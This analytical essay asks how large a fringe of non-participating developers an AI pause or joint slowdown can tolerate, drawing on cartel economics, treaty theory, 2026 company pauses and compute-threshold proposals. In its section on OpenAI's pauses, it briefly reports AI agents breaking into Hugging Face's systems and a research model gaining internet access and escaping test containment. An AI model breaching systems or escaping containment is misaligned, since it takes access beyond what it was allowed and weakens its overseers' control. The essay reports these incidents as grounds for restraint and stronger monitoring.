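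Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some of the company's safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether to release a model that someone could misuse, it also considers which models are already public. If others are equally capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept security for its model weights that matches what others apply to comparable models. The wording about competitors goes back at least to the February 2025 version. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and has revised it three times, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

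Google's reasoning is sound for a single release but risky as a general practice, because each company can correctly conclude that its own model adds little to the existing danger while all of them together add a great deal. OpenAI's four conditions guard against this better than Google's wording, because they require OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to admit publicly that it has lowered them.

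These clauses are good evidence that leading developers expect others not to stop, but not that the others would catch up. The companies also gain commercially from not having to wait, which is a reason not to treat their rules as neutral forecasts.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times alone. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and by August the company had early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards and a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it did not pause.

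In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, OpenAI had tightened its containment and monitoring, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes.

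The two pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop for its own reasons while its rivals continue, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those rivals would catch up. Together they lasted about 25 days, so even if both had halted all of OpenAI's progress, outsiders working at their normal pace would have gained 0.8 months. Estimates of the lag differ by several months, so a change that small would not be detectable.

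By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's models moved about a month closer to the frontier between July and November. But Raschka measured the November lag against a model from Anthropic, which had not paused, so OpenAI's pauses cannot explain the smaller gap.

Outside developers could hardly have defeated the purpose of these pauses in any case. OpenAI wanted to stop its own agents from escaping their test environments, and better containment at OpenAI is useful whether or not Moonshot keeps training. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not delay US developers overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

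### The debate over a joint slowdown

Amodei's September 2026 essay shifted the discussion from pauses by single companies to a slowdown by all the leading ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk backed the idea. Within days, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead. Leicht reported that President Trump had indicated he was not interested in making a slowdown binding.

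A slowdown also carries legal risk, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. OpenAI wrote in September that it would develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

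The suit could leave more developers outside an agreement. If companies fear being taken to court for discussing restraint, fewer will join, and those that stay out will include well-funded American developers with unrestricted access to chips. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

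By late autumn the companies were asking for government action. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a slowdown as collective action among developers combined with government intervention and international collaboration. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

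Chinese officials rejected the idea of a pause within days, and Chinese advisers were still rejecting it in December. These statements are good evidence of outsiders' stated positions, but the debate produced no evidence of how they would act, because the leading developers never slowed down together. Nobody could observe whether Chinese progress falters without new US models to copy, or whether researchers and customers move elsewhere.

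### Limits on releases

The US limits on model releases in June 2026 are even weaker evidence. A release limit keeps a finished model from some or all customers, but its developer can continue to train the next one, much as an oil producer can pump as much as before and put the oil in storage. The developer can therefore lose some of its lead in the market while its unreleased models move further ahead of its competitors' models.

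A month later, Moonshot and Alibaba released the models that seemed to cut the US lead to weeks. A large model takes months to plan and train, so both companies must have begun well before June, not in response to the limits. At most, the limits could have made the Chinese models look closer to the frontier by keeping better US models out of the comparison.

Chow found that Washington was still undecided in July about how tightly to control access to frontier US models. Axios reported that by August OpenAI and Anthropic faced a voluntary federal review before release, though its details were not public. Longer limits on access would at least affect copying, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use. If Chinese progress slowed noticeably after the leaders had kept their best models private for six months or more, that would be the first direct evidence of how much r depends on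 having new models to copy.

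## How large a fringe restraint can tolerate

How large a fringe a restraint can tolerate depends on its aim, which may be to hold up a price, limit everyone's total output, or prevent any single producer from doing something prohibited. Producers can sometimes hold up a price while outsiders make more than half of the product, but a single outsider can defeat a ban on making something dangerous.

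### How separate producers' restraint combines

Economists traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of its members' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides the result for everyone. If each family on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

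When restraint aims to limit total output or support a price, the result depends on the combined output of all producers. A tonne withheld has the same effect on the market whoever withholds it, so members can offset an outsider's extra tonne by withholding one more themselves. Members cannot compensate in this way when the aim is to keep every producer within a limit, because the result then depends on the least restrained producer (the weakest-link rule).

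Hirshleifer concluded that people contribute closer to the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and fall furthest short under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a family that neglects its stretch of sea wall floods its own house too, so it cannot free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), and the results strongly supported the theory.

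This is encouraging for a ban only if every producer wants to keep the line from being crossed. A producer has no reason to stop if it sees no danger in crossing or expects a rival to cross anyway. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

### The smallest share that can hold a price

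Suppose members want to raise the price by t percent and will cut their output by at most c percent. By the same steps as in the leakage formula, they have to withhold t × (eD + eS(1 − S)) percent of total sales. A cut of c percent in their own output removes S × c percent, so they succeed if S × c is at least that large. Solving for S gives the smallest workable member share:

S ≥ (eD + eS) / (c/t + eS)

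In the metal market, members cut output by 20 percent and the price rose by 25 percent, while outsiders' output stayed constant. With c/t at 0.8, eD at 0.64 and eS at zero, the formula gives a share of 0.8, which matches the eight in ten producers who took part.

Now suppose c equals t, so that members accept a 10 percent cut for a 10 percent rise in price. Their revenue falls by only 1 percent (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99), and they save the cost of the output they no longer make. The table gives the largest share of output that the fringe can then hold.

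| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of fringe supply 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 69% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 54% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 31% | 20% |

With a demand elasticity of 0.3, restraint can work with a fringe of up to about 54 percent of output if the fringe's supply elasticity is 0.3, but only 35 percent if it is 1. Outsiders respond more strongly over time, so a group with half the market could hold its price at first but not later, even if no member leaves.

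The size of the cut members will accept depends on their profit margin. They lose only the margin on each unit they stop selling, so they gain as long as c/t is below the price divided by the margin. If the margin is half the price, c/t can be as high as 2. With the post-shale oil elasticities used earlier (0.34 and 0.53), members then need a share of at least 34 percent, compared with 57 percent if c equals t. OPEC+, with 46 percent, is therefore large enough to raise a price that is fairly close to its costs, but not to keep raising one already far above them. For tin in 1984, the elasticities of 0.3 and 0.42 imply a minimum share of 51 percent when c equals t, and the Council had 52 percent.

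The formula is exact if demand and outside supply are straight lines. Otherwise it is a linear approximation, reliable only for small changes. If both elasticities instead stay at 0.3 however far the price moves, a group with 46 percent of the market would have to cut its output by 40 percent to raise the price by half, while the formula gives 50 percent.

### Limiting a total

A group that wants to reduce total output does not need a minimum share in the same sense, because it may be willing to lose money. Any cut it makes lowers total output as long as leakage, the share of the cut that outsiders replace, stays below 100 percent. But the fringe limits how far the group can reduce the total.

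Suppose members hold half the market, the elasticity of demand is 0.3, and members want to reduce total output by 10 percent. If the elasticity of fringe supply is 0.3, they have to cut their own output by 30 percent. If it is 1, they have to cut by 53 percent. If members held only a fifth of the market and the elasticity of fringe supply were 1, total output would fall by only about 5 percent even if they stopped producing altogether.

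A fixed ceiling on total output is harder to keep than a one-time reduction. When outsiders' output grows for reasons unrelated to the restraint, as Soviet oil output did in the 1970s, members have to cut their own output by another unit for each unit outsiders add.

### When a group holds together

A group large enough to reach its aim may still lose members. Under the definition used by d'Aspremont and colleagues, a group is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

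The table applies their equations to ten identical firms, scaled so that each would earn $100 under competition.

| Members | A member earns | It would earn if it left | An outsider earns | It would earn if it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $101.0 | $100.5 | $102.0 | $102.3 |
| 3 | $102.3 | $102.0 | $104.7 | $104.2 |
| 4 | $104.2 | $104.7 | $108.5 | $106.7 |
| 8 | $119.0 | $129.9 | $141.7 | $125.4 |

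Only a group of three is stable, because an outsider gains by joining a group of two and a member gains by leaving a group of four. Yet every member would be better off in a group of eight.

D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable group always exists by adding one firm at a time until no outsider wants to join. The last firm to join did so because it gained, so it would lose by leaving. The proof fails if firms are so small that one departure leaves the price unchanged, because a member then always profits by leaving and no group is stable.

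Treaties between governments have a similar problem, and Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, derives the same small number for them. In a simple version of his example, a country that cuts its emissions by x units more than it would choose alone bears a net cost of x²/2 and gives every other country a benefit of x. Members choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, so each of m members cuts m − 1 units. With three members, each cuts 2 units and gains 2 overall. A country that left would also gain 2, from the smaller cuts of the remaining pair, so it has no reason to leave. With four members, each gains 4.5 but would gain 6 by leaving. At most three countries therefore take part, however many there are.

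Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, treaties without an outside enforcer achieve little more than having no treaty. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), he concluded that all 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only if the total gain from it is small.

The reason is that members have to punish a country that leaves, and the punishment hurts them too. Suppose a country gives up 50 units to cooperate, and each cooperating country provides 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all 200 cooperate, each gains 150. If one leaves, the other 199 still gain 149 each by carrying on, so nobody would believe a threat to stop, and the country that left gets 199 units without giving up anything. Now suppose cooperating means giving up 199.5 units. If one country left, the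 others would lose by carrying on, so they would stop. That keeps every country in the treaty, but each gains only half a unit from it.

These results may be too pessimistic. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus about small groups rests on examples with particular mathematical forms. Harstad notes that real agreements are often much larger than three countries. One explanation he offers is that members can choose how long their agreement lasts. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. They also invest less in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can expect tougher terms in the next negotiation. The lower investment also hurts the absent country, which gives it a reason to join.

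Some agreements have many members because they require little of them. The Montreal Protocol has many members even though it requires a lot. Barrett attributes the difference between it and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change partly to Montreal's trade bans, which Kyoto lacked.

### Minimum-participation clauses

A treaty can also deter free-riding by binding nobody until enough countries have joined. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause of this kind, but that researchers know little about how well it works. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014) explain in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* that the threshold can be a number of members or a share of total contributions.

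A minimum-participation clause removes the advantage of staying out for any country whose absence would stop the treaty. In Harstad's example, ten countries that cooperated would gain 40.5 each, but one that left would gain 72. If the agreement lapsed with fewer than ten members, a country that left would gain nothing, so all ten would stay.

This depends on the others abandoning the agreement when one country is missing. Nine members would still gain 32 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to lower the threshold, and a country that expected this could refuse to join. The clause also gives bargaining power to any country whose membership the treaty needs to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not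 take effect without Russia, which joined in late 2004 after years of negotiation.

The right threshold depends on the aim. A share of output makes sense for holding a price or limiting a total, so the Montreal Protocol required ratification by eleven countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption. If the aim is to ban something entirely, a threshold based on share could be met without the producer that matters most. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests therefore requires all 44 listed countries with nuclear technology to ratify. Several have not, including the United States and China, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

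### A line that no one may cross

Suppose ten outsiders each have an independent 5 percent chance of growing too large for the restraint to tolerate while it is in force. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent, even though all ten together might have only 1 percent of the market. To keep the combined chance below 10 percent, members could leave at most two such producers out of the agreement.

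The outsiders' chances are unlikely to be independent if they use similar methods. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that anyone with their resources can cross the line, and that if it is possible, each of the ten outsiders has an even chance of doing so. Each outsider's chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one crosses is 10 percent, rather than the 40 percent it would be if their chances were independent. The average number that cross is the same in both cases, but when the chances are linked, any success would probably involve about five outsiders, which would be much harder to contain than one.

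Outsiders' chances also depend on what members do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown by US developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have less to copy or steal. If restraint by members cuts each outsider's chance from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and those chances are independent, the combined chance is 22 percent. Outsiders can also help one another. If one instead publishes a model just short of the line, and this raises each outsider's chance from 5 percent to 10 percent, the combined chance is 65 percent under the same assumption.

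A single figure for all outsiders doesn't show which of them matter. If one strong outsider has a 30 percent chance and nine weak ones have about 2 percent each, the combined chance is 43 percent, close to the 40 percent for ten equal outsiders. But recruiting the strong one reduces it to 18 percent, whereas recruiting one of the ten equal outsiders reduces it only from 40 to 37 percent. The 40 percent figure is therefore useful mainly as a warning that small risks add up. The number of outsiders is of little use unless we also know how capable each one is and how much they share.

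### What a pause in AI would have to control

How large a fringe an AI pause can tolerate depends on whether the pause aims to limit the total compute in use, keep the most capable model anywhere below some level, or gain time for safety work.

A limit on total compute would restrict how many experiments developers can run and how many copies of their models can work at once, so the fringe's share of compute matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Suppose all those companies joined a freeze, while the owners of the other 4.5 million chips, 22 percent of the total, stayed out and doubled their stock every year. To keep the total constant, members would have to switch off 29 percent of their chips by the end of the first year and 86 percent by the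 end of the second. In the third year, outsiders' chips alone would exceed the original total. A limit on total compute can therefore tolerate a substantial fringe for a short time, but for longer only if members control the supply of new chips.

If members aim to keep the most capable model below a limit, a single outsider able to reach it defeats that aim, however many other outsiders are unable to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point about hardware in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where they write that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion of the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips may be unaccounted for. That is only 5 percent of the total, but if they were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could repeat the training of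 Grok 4, the largest run of known size, in about two weeks. They are probably spread among many owners, so most of them don't threaten such a limit.

The time members gain for safety work depends on the nearest outsider. In the catch-up model, that outsider takes G/r months to reach the level where members stopped, and outsiders further behind make no difference. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined, the next closest developer would need a couple of years. By these estimates, China's participation would roughly quadruple the time gained.

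Six months might be enough to improve security at the leading developers or repair widely used software, but it would not be enough for a safety problem that takes two years to solve. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make an AI much smarter than humans safe, so they want a halt that could last decades. Even the agreement with China would be too narrow for that.

Safety work often follows Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, since one developer's discovery can protect everyone if the developer shares it. Members can therefore use a pause well even if outsiders do no safety research. But members are also most tempted to leave the research to each other under the best-shot rule, so a pause agreement may need to specify who will do it.

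### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10<sup>25</sup>. Andrea Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>, as does Anthony Aguirre. At the rental price and efficiency assumed earlier, a run at the lowest limit costs about $1.4 million and one at the highest about $1.4 billion. Grok 4's training run was below the highest limit but about 500 times the lowest.

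A low limit prevents more of the dangerous models, but many more actors could exceed it, including some that inspectors would struggle to find. The table shows how long a hidden facility would need to train the largest model each limit allows, assuming H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Chips in the hidden facility | How easy it is to find | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
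|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly visible to satellites | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The second column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. They add that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if its owner deliberately hides it. Their estimate relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

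An agreement with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations could tolerate many small hidden facilities, because none of them could reach the limit in a useful time. But a single container of chips would be enough to break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues would therefore require monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They also set a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of existing models, including those whose weights have been published.

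Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what now takes them five years. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han measured, the chips would need about nine months. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, though they admit such a ban is normally a bad idea. It would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

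Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as indispensable and would give each a veto over the agreement's technical body. They expect the two to bring in nearly all other countries through their influence, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions. Countries outside the agreement could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities in countries that tried to build superintelligence.

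This would go much further than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. It suits an agreement whose aim a single outsider could defeat, but the agreement would then depend on its members being willing to use force against a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Most of the other proposals focus on monitoring members. Only three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, and only the one by Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. The rest would let outsiders rent chips in a member country unless that country's own rules prevented it.
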